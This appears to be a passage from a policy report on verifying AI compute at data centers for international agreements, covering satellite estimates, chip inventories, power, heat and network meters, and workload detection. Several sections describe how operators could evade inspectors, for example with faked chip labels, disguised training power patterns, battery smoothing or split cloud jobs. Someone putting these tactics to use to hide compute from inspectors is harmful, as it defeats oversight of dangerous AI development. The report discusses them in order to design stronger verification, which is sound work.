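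Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the Commission's July 2026 draft revision of the scheme, which would give each data center an efficiency grade from A to G. Operators would measure the energy use of IT equipment at the rack, which would bring the data closer to what a chip account needs. Data centers that support defense and civil protection would be exempt, which would be hard to accept in an arms control agreement. The Commission would have to review the rules by the end of 2028 and would consider auditing some of the reported data.

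The Commission published the regulation on 21 September 2026. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the European Parliament and Council had two months to comment. Under the July draft, the first labels would be due by 15 August 2027.

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large clusters was closer to a declaration of computing capacity. But much of the public information on American sites comes from local permits.

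### What outsiders can estimate

In the United States, data centers with diesel backup generators or gas turbines normally need an air quality permit. Permit documents often list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints. Backup capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

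Satellite images show what the operator has actually built. Epoch's researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat the system can remove. At one building on Google's Omaha site, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute make one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

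144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Epoch has found the true cooling capacity in only one other case, and its estimate was almost exact there too. In other cases, it compared the model with less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those values. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

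Having several sources helps in estimating a data center's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. An inspector could use estimates like these to choose which declarations to question first.

Outside estimates can be far off if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. A declaration that named the type of equipment would have prevented the error, and analysts could then have used the satellite image to confirm the number of units.

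Satellite images can also contradict a company's public statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between announcements and visible activity at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and at the Colossus site in Memphis. In January 2026, a post on X announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling, which fits Epoch's estimate of about 335 MW for the first cluster, including overhead. The post may have been referring to the site's planned size. In a formal declaration, the operator would have to state how much equipment was running on a particular date.

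Some equipment can't be seen from outside. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot countries the substation may be too. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. Until then, inspectors would have to go inside to check the cooling system.

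## Finding undeclared changes in a declared data center

A declaration that is accurate when inspectors check it can be badly wrong six months later. At nuclear plants, the IAEA therefore repeats its design information verification (DIV), usually once a year. Repeat checks are useful there because tanks, pipes and walls mostly stay in place for decades, so inspectors have good reason to ask about anything that has moved.

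The inside of a data center changes much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that AI equipment typically has a useful life of four to six years, while US data center leases have historically run for 10 to 15. One building can therefore house two or three generations of chips under a single lease. An inspector who laser-scanned a data hall before and after a refit would learn little, because almost every rack would have changed.

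Repeat checks could still work if inspectors treated the building and its contents separately. Walls, power feeds, cooling pipes and cable routes change rarely enough for inspectors to check them through design information verification (DIV). Chips change all the time, so inspectors would have to account for them as inventory. The network is hard to cover with either method, because an operator can change it without building anything or moving a chip.

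### What can change, and what trace it leaves

| Change | Trace | Check most likely to find it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hall or power feed | Building work, trenches, transformers | Satellite images, permits, site visits | Weeks, often before the hall is running |
| Denser cooling | New pipes and pumps, perhaps more chillers outside | Comparison with the last laser scan | Next visit, or weeks if the equipment is outdoors |
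| Newer chips in the same racks | Deliveries, removals, new labels | Checks at the exits, random samples of chips | Same day at the exits, otherwise the next visit |
| More links between chips | New cables and switches | Cameras, tracing a sample of cables | Days with cameras, otherwise the next visit |
| More links between sites | Fiber work, carrier contracts, newly active fibers | Inspection of the rooms where cables enter | Next visit |
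| Software settings that regroup a cluster | Configuration records | Automatic comparison with the declared settings | Minutes with trusted monitoring, otherwise perhaps never |

The times are estimates, not trial results. Outdoor work should be the easiest to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellites reliable for finding facilities above about 10 MW, and say that cooling equipment is the main feature distinguishing data centers from other buildings. Analysts watching a declared site also know where to look. But an operator who filled an empty room in an existing building might leave no trace outside.

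### New chips at the same power

Suppose an operator declares a hall with 40 MW of IT power, filled with H100s. At about 820 chips per megawatt, the hall holds about 32,800. The operator then replaces them with newer chips that draw the same total power. The last column of the table below assumes the chips run at a third of their peak 8-bit speed.

| Chips in the hall | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations |
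|---|---|---|
| H100s, as declared | 32,800 | 535 days |
| 72-GPU racks | 45,200 | 388 days |
| Chips as efficient as the mix Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in late 2028 | 91,600 | 191 days |

At full load, the electricity meter would read the same in all three cases. An inspector relying on the old declaration would conclude that the hall could not reach 10²⁷ operations within a year. With the most efficient chips, it could do so in just over six months. If inspectors came once a year, the operator could replace the chips up to about 174 days after a visit and still finish the training run before the next visit.

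Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a hall refitted after three years would have roughly four times the computing capacity for the same power. They also suggest "power accounting", in which inspectors compare a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should need. This could reveal extra chips, but it would miss replacement chips that do more computing with the same power.

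The 72-GPU racks would hold only about 18,100 GPUs in total, so the number of chips would fall by 45% while computing capacity rose by 38%. Inspectors who only counted chips could mistake this increase in capacity for a decrease, so they need to record the chip model as well as the number.

That refit would be hard to hide, because racks drawing 140 kilowatts each need liquid cooling. A newer chip that fitted the old servers would leave little evidence apart from deliveries and labels. If the operator had replaced every server, inspectors could detect the change by reading one genuine label. If it had upgraded only a tenth of them to the most efficient chips, capacity would have risen by 18%, and inspectors who checked 29 servers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one upgraded server.

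Labels can be faked. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme. Prosecutors say the smugglers used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors after the real servers had gone to China.

An operator hiding an upgrade would put an old label on a new chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number and confirming with a cryptographic identity check of a powered-on chip. A speed test would be weaker evidence because the operator could slow the new chip down.

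### New links between the same chips

Suppose the H100s stay where they are, in 256 groups of 128. The operator has declared that the groups cannot train a model together because the links between them are too slow. Scher and Thiergart describe a network switch that could enforce this, with one setting for normal speeds of about 400 Gbit/s and another for about 1 Mbit/s. If the operator secretly switches to the normal setting, the chip count and the building's appearance stay the same.

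| Training run | One group alone | All 256 groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 137 days | 13 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 37 years | 54 days |

As at Fordow, only the connections between the machines have changed. Monthly inspectors would probably arrive in time to stop the larger run, but far too late to stop the smaller one. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras and random inspections to check the switches.

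Lawful use of the fast setting would complicate inspection. At 1 Mbit/s, a group would need about 75 days to load a 405-billion-parameter model, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours. If every group used that allowance, the hall would have 128 lawful switchovers a day. Inspectors would need an automatic record of how long each one lasted.

Operators can also divide a network purely in software, and a camera would not show when they changed the settings. Inspectors would then need a trusted record of the configuration. Removing the cables between groups would be a simpler safeguard, because technicians would need time to put them back and would have to do it in view of the cameras.

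### An equipment list for a data center

The list below applies the IAEA's test for essential equipment to a data center. It contains the items that determine whether the site can run and what it can do. It is an inference from nuclear practice, not a published proposal.

| Item | Why a change would matter |
|---|---|
| Transformers, switchgear, generators and large batteries | They limit how many chips can run |
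| Chillers, pumps and the main coolant pipes | They limit the power each hall and rack can use |
| Rack positions, with the chip model in each | A newer model raises capacity at the same power |
| Network switches and cable panels between racks and halls | They determine how many chips can work on one job |
| Computers that control the network settings | Staff can use them to regroup a cluster |
| Every cable leaving the site, including unused fibers | It could connect the chips to another site |
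| Loading docks and the store for spare chips | Undeclared chips could enter or accumulate there |

Individual chips would go in the inventory instead, because a list that included them would go out of date every day. The list has to include every external cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording devices on all the information-carrying wires between a cluster and the outside world. An operator could defeat that method with one unlisted wire.

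### Inspections, cameras, seals and exits

On-site inspection is the most widely proposed of these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven included inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras, and five included limits on network speed or delay.

Several researchers have also rated how ready the methods are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) defines "high" readiness to mean that there are no technological hurdles.

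| Method | Published rating |
|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips on site | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, less than a year. Barnett and colleagues: high readiness for periodic inspections. Avellar and Grunewald: established, high effectiveness |
| Portal monitoring (watching everything that enters or leaves) | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, less than two years |
| Tamper-evident seals or packaging | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, one to five years |
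| Continuous monitoring by inspectors or cameras | Barnett and colleagues: high readiness |
| Remote video inspection | Avellar and Grunewald: relatively established, medium effectiveness |
| Design checks for hidden rooms | Baker and colleagues: a supplement to stronger methods |

The ratings are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher contributed to two of the sources. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates and assume political support comparable to that behind the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Most of the ratings describe whether people could introduce a method rather than how often it would catch a change. Avellar and Grunewald do rate effectiveness, but for finding chips that have left an authorized site.

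Inspections need some surprise to be effective. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice, random timing and random samples of chips. To protect trade secrets, Belfield suggests that inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks only for tampering with remote monitoring. This check would not detect every undeclared change, because an operator could add a cable without touching the monitoring equipment.

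Cameras can monitor a data center between visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that an attempt to block one would be recorded. They warn that an operator could replace a live feed with AI-generated video, and suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement independently.

Portal monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a backpack, so portal monitoring at a data center would have to cover people and small parcels as well as trucks.

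Seals suit disused doors, cable panels and stores of spare chips. They are less practical on racks that technicians often have to open.

Baker and colleagues suggest visiting data centers during construction to check that the buildings have no hidden room for an undeclared cluster. Tracing cables and pipes would also help, because even 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 1.2 MW of power and a similar amount of cooling.

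### How many lawful changes to expect

The example site has 200,000 GPUs in about 2,800 racks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in which staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, the example site would replace about 900 failed GPUs a year, or 17 a week.

A busy AI company might replace many more. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a large computer at the same center, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Utilization was about 51% for its A100 chips and only 20% for its recently installed H100s. If heavier use made replacements ten times as common, the example site would have about 25 a day.

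Faults that don't require replacing a chip also matter to inspectors. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 1,000 of this site's 200,000 GPUs would be out of service at any moment. Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with failures, which would mean 10,000 to 40,000 spare GPUs here. Unless the operator had declared them, inspectors could not tell reasonable spares from a hidden cluster.

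Planned replacement would involve far more chips than repairs, but its pace is uncertain. Fortune (2026) says that the largest cloud companies spread the cost of their GPUs over about five or six years, and cites an argument that the chips' economic lives are much shorter. SiliconANGLE argues that GPUs last significantly longer than many critics claim. Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers in 2025 while Meta lengthened its own, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Inspectors also can't tell from an accounting schedule when a chip will leave the building.

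| Time before replacement | GPUs replaced each year | Racks replaced each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67,000 | 930 |
| 5 years | 40,000 | 560 |
| 6 years | 33,000 | 470 |

With replacement every five years and the lower repair rate, inspectors would process about 1,460 lawful events a year, or 28 a week. A small team could probably manage that at one site. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Replacing a fifth of them each year would involve about 56,000 racks of 72 chips, more than twice the number of seals the IAEA verified in 2025. An AI inspectorate would need to scan most labels automatically and have its inspectors check the discrepancies.

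### A reporting rule and a trial

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice before chips move. That is reasonable for a delivery of racks, but if the rule also covered moving a spare chip from the storeroom to a server, a single failure could leave an eight-GPU server idle for two weeks. US export rules, by contrast, require reports too rarely. Avellar and Grunewald note that approved data centers abroad must keep inventory logs and report every six months, so the 191-day training run in the first example could almost fit between two reports.

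A workable rule would treat routine repairs differently from changes in what the site can do:

- The operator gives 14 days' notice of a new hall, power feed, cooling system, chip model or link between halls or sites. The same applies to any regrouping that would create a larger cluster than the declared maximum.
- When technicians replace a failed chip with the same model from the declared spares, they log both serial numbers that day and keep the old chip for inspection.
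- Every 90 days, the operator submits a complete register, and inspectors compare it with the logs.

Small changes should be added together when deciding whether an operator must give notice. Otherwise an operator could upgrade one row at a time and never reach the level that requires it. A limit of 5% growth since the last declaration might suit a high training threshold, but it would be much too loose for a treaty that restricted clusters of 16 chips.

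Governments could try this at one working data center before negotiating a treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends exercises in which a team looks for ways around the checks. In a six-month trial, the operator could keep working normally while secretly making agreed changes of every type in the first table. Inspectors would record which changes they found and how long that took, along with false alarms, staff hours, lost computing time and any confidential information they saw.

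The trial would need many planted changes. If inspectors found 20 out of 20, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To establish a rate of at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59. At the example site, that would mean planting about ten changes a month among some 120 lawful ones.

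## What meters at a data center's boundary can show

Cameras and inspectors can detect changes to a data center's equipment, but most of what the equipment does leaves no visible trace. Inspectors could also install meters at the boundary to measure the electricity going in, the heat coming out and the data moving both ways while the chips work.

In a nuclear plant, a flow key measurement point (KMP) measures the controlled material itself. If the scale shows 50 kg of uranium arriving, the recorded inventory rises by 50 kg. Counting chips at a loading dock works in much the same way. But computation never crosses the boundary, so a meter there can only record something that computation uses or produces. An inspector can use the reading to calculate an upper limit on the computation done or to check whether the operator's account is plausible, but not as an entry in a material balance.

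### From readings to a compute account

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to build an account of computing from sensors outside the chips:

- Count the hours for which chips were active, and work out how many of those hours the declared jobs needed.
- Estimate the number of operations from the energy used, and compare it with the number in the declared jobs.
- Compare the pattern of power or data traffic with the pattern expected from each declared job.

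An electricity meter on the unit that distributes power to each server could be enough to count active hours. Working out how many hours a job needed is harder, because a chip's utilization (the share of its peak speed that it achieves) can range from below 1% to about 90%.

The example site again has 10,000 H100s, which are active for all 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator declares jobs totaling 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors have confirmed that total. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform at most about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

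| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours the jobs needed | Unexplained chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 7.2 million | 0 |
| 40% | 6.7 million | 0.5 million |
| 50% | 5.3 million | 1.9 million |

Baker and colleagues would assume high utilization, so that an operator could not gain hidden hours by running its chips more efficiently than inspectors expected. But an honest operator whose chips ran at 37% would then have to explain 1.9 million hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their software, perhaps with compensation, but between rival states that help would mean handing over technology.

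### How much computing a power reading allows

A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data center, but the inspector would have to subtract cooling and other overhead, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring every AI chip separately avoids most of this error, but it could require redesigning the servers and installing thousands of instruments.

Even a server's own consumption is hard to predict. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts drew at most 8.4 kilowatts on AI work. A reading of 10.2 megawatts could therefore come from 1,000 servers at their rated power or about 1,210 at the highest measured power, a difference of roughly 1,700 GPUs.

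The energy needed for each operation varies too. It depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a meter outside the chip shows none of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading would fail to rule out. In simplified notation, the limit set by energy is:

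H = [u × (a − b) + s] ÷ c

H is the hidden work and u is the declared work, both as fractions of the machine's peak capacity. The most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use are a and b, and c is the least that a hidden one could use. The last term, s, is the uncertainty about overhead energy, divided by the machine's capacity.

With invented values of u = 0.5, a = 1.2, b = 0.8, c = 0.5 and s = 0.025, H is 0.45, so the operator could hide work equal to 45% of the machine's capacity. If inspectors re-ran the declared jobs and narrowed the range for their energy use to between 0.98 and 1.02, H would fall to 0.09. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free, so the true limit is the smaller of H, which is set by energy, and the free time. Here half the machine time is free, so H is the limit.

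The researchers then measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. The table applies their results to the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, which could perform at most 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The table is only illustrative, because H100s may behave differently from A100s.

| Case | H | Hidden operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from a power reading alone | 1.16 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
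| Work that one test schedule could hide | At least 0.41 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Upper limit with the most added restrictions | 0.059 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

H can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The last figure is about the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It is three times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, but only about 0.3% of a 10²⁷ threshold. All three figures assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared jobs really ran, but a power meter cannot confirm that those jobs ran.

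### Recognizing training by its rhythm

Power readings can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a typical large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, drawing less power during the exchange. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how a facility's power can fall from nearly full load toward an idle level of 20–25% within seconds. When chips serve a model, requests arrive at irregular times, so the power usually varies with no regular pattern.

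In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a facility's electricity meter could pick up this rhythm. They used simulated data because real measurements at this scale are proprietary. Their software tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

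The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. A billing meter that recorded one total every 15 minutes would not show the rhythm.

With a 1% false-alarm rate, a site could expect about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. The researchers therefore combined the day's results in a stricter test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They also tried eight general ways of disguising training. Only one type worked often, and its strongest version escaped the stricter test for a whole day in 13% of runs. In a real training test on a model with only 30 million parameters, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same quality. The increase could be quite different for a leading model.

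A steady beat in power draw does not prove that the chips are training a model, because some large batches of serving work also repeat regularly. It also gives little idea of a training run's size, which is a problem if the site has permission for small runs. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth the beat away, and operators may have a legitimate reason to install them, since grid engineers want to smooth the same swings. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, possibly deep inside the building.

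### Experiments on real chips

Three experiments in 2026 took real measurements, all of them at the chip:

- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that feed one Nvidia H200.
- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips' own sensors, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second.
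- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's current during permitted work and then looked for anything that differed from the recording.

| Study | Size of the test | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy in separating training, serving and non-AI work | At least 99% caught for three of four disguises. For the fourth, 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
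| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs at once | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one GPU, using one model with 168 million parameters | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 episodes hidden within serving caught, after a median of 3 seconds |

None of these tests used more than eight GPUs together, whereas a large training run uses thousands. Disguises new to the detector were the hardest to detect, and a state would have more time and money to invent them than these researchers did. However, the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%.

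False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. In Kimpson's 8.8 hours of permitted work, the GPU spent less than half an hour serving and was idle the rest of the time. If each GPU at a 200,000-GPU site raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 23,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing at once, but none of these studies tested that.

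Kimpson's method needs no examples of cheating to learn from, but it does need a good recording of every permitted workload. If inspectors leave one out, the monitor may raise false alarms almost constantly while that workload runs. Some faulty recordings make the monitor miss training without raising any false alarms, so inspectors can't tell that it isn't working. The same can happen if the operator trains a model during the recording. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and later test the monitor with known training.

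An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. Ansari is concerned that, in the longer term, training and serving may become more alike and so harder to tell apart.

### Heat as a check on electricity

In a liquid-cooled hall, inspectors could measure heat where the coolant pipes cross the boundary. They would need the rate of flow and the difference in temperature between the water going in and coming out:

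heat = flow × 4,190 joules per kg per °C × rise in temperature

If all the heat from a hall with 36.7 MW of IT power went into water that warms by 10°C, the pipes would have to carry about 880 kg of water a second. If the measurements of flow and temperature rise each had an independent error of 2%, the combined error would be 2.8%, or about 1 MW, which is enough to power almost 1,200 H100-equivalents in modern racks. In many halls, air carries away some of the heat, which would add to the error.

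Heat readings would be too slow to show the rhythm of training, because water takes time to warm up and circulate. They also wouldn't make it easier to estimate operations from energy. Their main use would be to check the electricity meter. Baker and colleagues point out that a site could have hidden power cables or unmetered generators, and suggest comparing measured power with the cooling equipment and the heat released. Together, the two meters would give inspectors an energy balance that would reveal a hidden power supply, but not a hidden training run.

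### Network traffic and the two-terabyte model

A traffic meter on the cables leaving a site records how much data moves, when and in which direction. Encryption usually hides the content. The volume is still informative because large models are large files. Take a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each:

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

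So a 100 Gbit/s link could carry the whole model out of the building in under three minutes. On a busy link, the transfer might look like ordinary traffic. Governments could both meter the link and cap its speed. The last column below assumes a training text of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each, or 60 terabytes.

| Cap on traffic | Time to move the model | Time to load the training text |
|---|---|---|
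| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 80 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 13 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 5.6 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 56 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 1.5 years |

Joint training with other sites might need around 15 Gbit/s for a model with 500 billion parameters, so a cap of 1 Gbit/s or less would also hamper it. Even the lowest cap would let the data center send users about 300,000 tokens of text a second, though images and video would need far more capacity.

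But a cap does not slow training inside the boundary once the starting model and the data are there, and training on text that the model itself generates needs little outside data. Storing the same model at half a byte per parameter also shrinks the file from two terabytes to 0.5, so it crosses the link in a quarter of the time. Even two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a cap would be of little use unless inspectors also checked what people carry in and out.

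### Taps inside the cluster

A network tap copies the data, so it can provide much better evidence than a meter that counts bytes at the edge. Baker and colleagues consider two positions for taps within a cluster. Next to a chip, a tap could capture almost everything, but it would have to handle terabytes a second on links that manufacturers build tightly into the hardware. Between servers, the rate is closer to 100 gigabytes a second and the equipment is easier to modify, but the tap can't capture what happens inside each server.

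Either way, one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so inspectors would have to keep random samples or analyze the data as it passed. They would then have to prove from this data that the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

### Who has to trust the instruments

The verifier needs to know that the readings are real and that nothing bypasses the instrument. Rahman and Tajdari's method is the hardest to use in a treaty because its readings come from the operator's own chips, so it would need special hardware to stop the operator from falsifying them. The verifier's own probe or meter avoids this problem, but someone has to guard it and check the wiring.

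The operator, by contrast, worries that the instrument will reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to work out a model's design and even reconstruct users' text. Baker and colleagues would let the operator examine a random sample of the devices, and would have inspectors read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as the IAEA does.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's computers. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and presents the design as a working draft for experts to criticize. It would work like this:

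1. The operator divides its servers into closed groups, or pods. For serving, a pod could be as small as a few hundred chips. Each pod may communicate with the outside only through a tapped link.
2. The tap turns the passing data into short codes called hashes, which serve as cryptographic commitments. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator receives a copy and recalculates them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
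3. The operator stores the original data, or keeps a way to reproduce it.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
5. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation and test whether it followed the rules. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

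Both sides would need to trust only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal, which each side could examine under a microscope. The re-run has to match the original exactly, which Cankaya argues is possible if the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together.

With sampling, the verifier doesn't have to check every record. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however large the site. But 0.1% of a very large site's computation can still be a lot. At Colossus 2, it would be about 10²⁴ operations every 12 days, which is the draft treaty's ceiling for one training run.

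Random checks also cannot find work that never passed through a tap. Cankaya would therefore compare the memory and computing capacity that the recorded jobs should have used with what the hardware could provide. A large gap would suggest hidden work. This comparison is the closest the design comes to a nuclear material balance, but the draft only sketches it. An optional check would fill a machine's memory with random data and request pieces of it at short notice, which would show that the memory held nothing else.

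The design suits serving better than training. Chips that train together exchange so much data that the closed group might have to include the entire cluster. Otherwise, taps would have to sample the fast links inside the cluster, and engineers are still testing whether they can split those signals reliably. But if inspectors could account for all the work in a serving pod, they would also know that the pod had done no significant training.

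Nobody has built the complete system. The filter that would remove hidden messages from the tapped links does not yet exist in the form Cankaya wants. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to stop the operator from getting data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya hopes all this could cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets rather than estimates.

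## Data centers with many tenants or both AI and other work

A power meter is easiest to interpret when one company controls all the equipment it measures. In many data centers, several companies share a building, or one company runs AI alongside databases, websites and simulations. Inspectors then have to find someone who knows enough to sign a declaration, and they have to check the AI work without searching through unrelated work.

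### Who knows what

In the simplest case, one operator owns the building and the hardware and runs AI alongside other work, as a national weather center might. It knows which chips it has, how they are connected and what jobs they run, so it can formally account for all of them.

In a colocation building, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own hardware. The landlord knows the floor plan and how much power each tenant buys, but may not know which chips are in the racks. If a tenant rents its chips to others, the tenant may not know what those customers run on them.

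In a cloud, the provider owns the hardware and many customers share it. The provider knows which chips each customer used and for how long, because it bills for them. It can also measure the traffic between machines. Billing records are a good start for a compute account, but they don't show whether a customer trained an AI model or ran an engineering simulation.

| Arrangement | Who can sign for the building and power | Who can sign for the chips and network | Who can sign for the jobs |
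|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Colocation | Landlord | Each tenant | Each tenant or its customers |
| Cloud | Provider or its landlord | Provider | Each customer, with the provider confirming the chip-hours |

A government could collect these partial declarations and submit them together, as a nuclear authority does with its operators' reports. It could also compare them. Suppose a landlord supplies a tenant with 3 MW of IT power and the tenant declares 1,000 H100s. At about 820 H100s per megawatt, 1,000 would need only 1.2 MW. The tenant would have to explain the other 1.8 MW, which could power nearly 1,500 more H100s.

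### What cloud providers have to check

The US regulates cloud customers mainly through its rules on chip exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can apply to sell chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China and Macau, and the bureau decides each application individually. The buyer must have strict "know your customer" procedures to keep prohibited parties, such as military users, from using the chips remotely.

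The exporter must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company based there. If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users not named in the license application, unless the bureau agrees.

These are conditions for a license, so they do not bind a cloud provider that never needed one. Neither these conditions nor the November 2026 rule on remote access creates a general duty for cloud providers to report large training runs.

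Customer checks can establish who is paying, but a customer can split a job. Suppose providers had to report anyone who rented enough chips in a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. At a third of peak 8-bit speed, that is about 4.2 million H100-hours, or 5,850 H100s running for 30 days. Ten apparently unrelated customers with 585 chips each could together perform as many operations, while each stayed at a tenth of the limit.

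If the ten were training one model in the same cloud, their machines would have to exchange data, and the provider could notice the traffic without reading it. If they used ten different clouds, someone would have to combine the providers' records. That person or organization would learn a great deal about which companies rent AI chips, so customers and governments would want strict limits on how the data is used.

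### Four ways to declare a mixed building

A hypothetical building has four halls, each with 10 MW of IT power. An AI company fills hall A with 8,200 H100s. A bank and a government agency keep ordinary servers in halls B and C. A cloud provider has 2,000 H100s among its other machines in hall D.

| What the declaration covers | Main cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The whole building | Inspectors enter all four halls, and the bank or agency may refuse or move out | Smallest of the four |
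| Hall A, with its own power and network | Separate switchgear, cooling pipes and cables | The chips in hall D, and any hidden in B or C |
| AI chips in any hall | Two companies keep registers, and inspectors still have to look for chips in B and C | Processors that the definition of an AI chip leaves out |
| Certain periods or jobs | Detailed records, and inspectors available when the work runs | Whatever the chips do the rest of the time |

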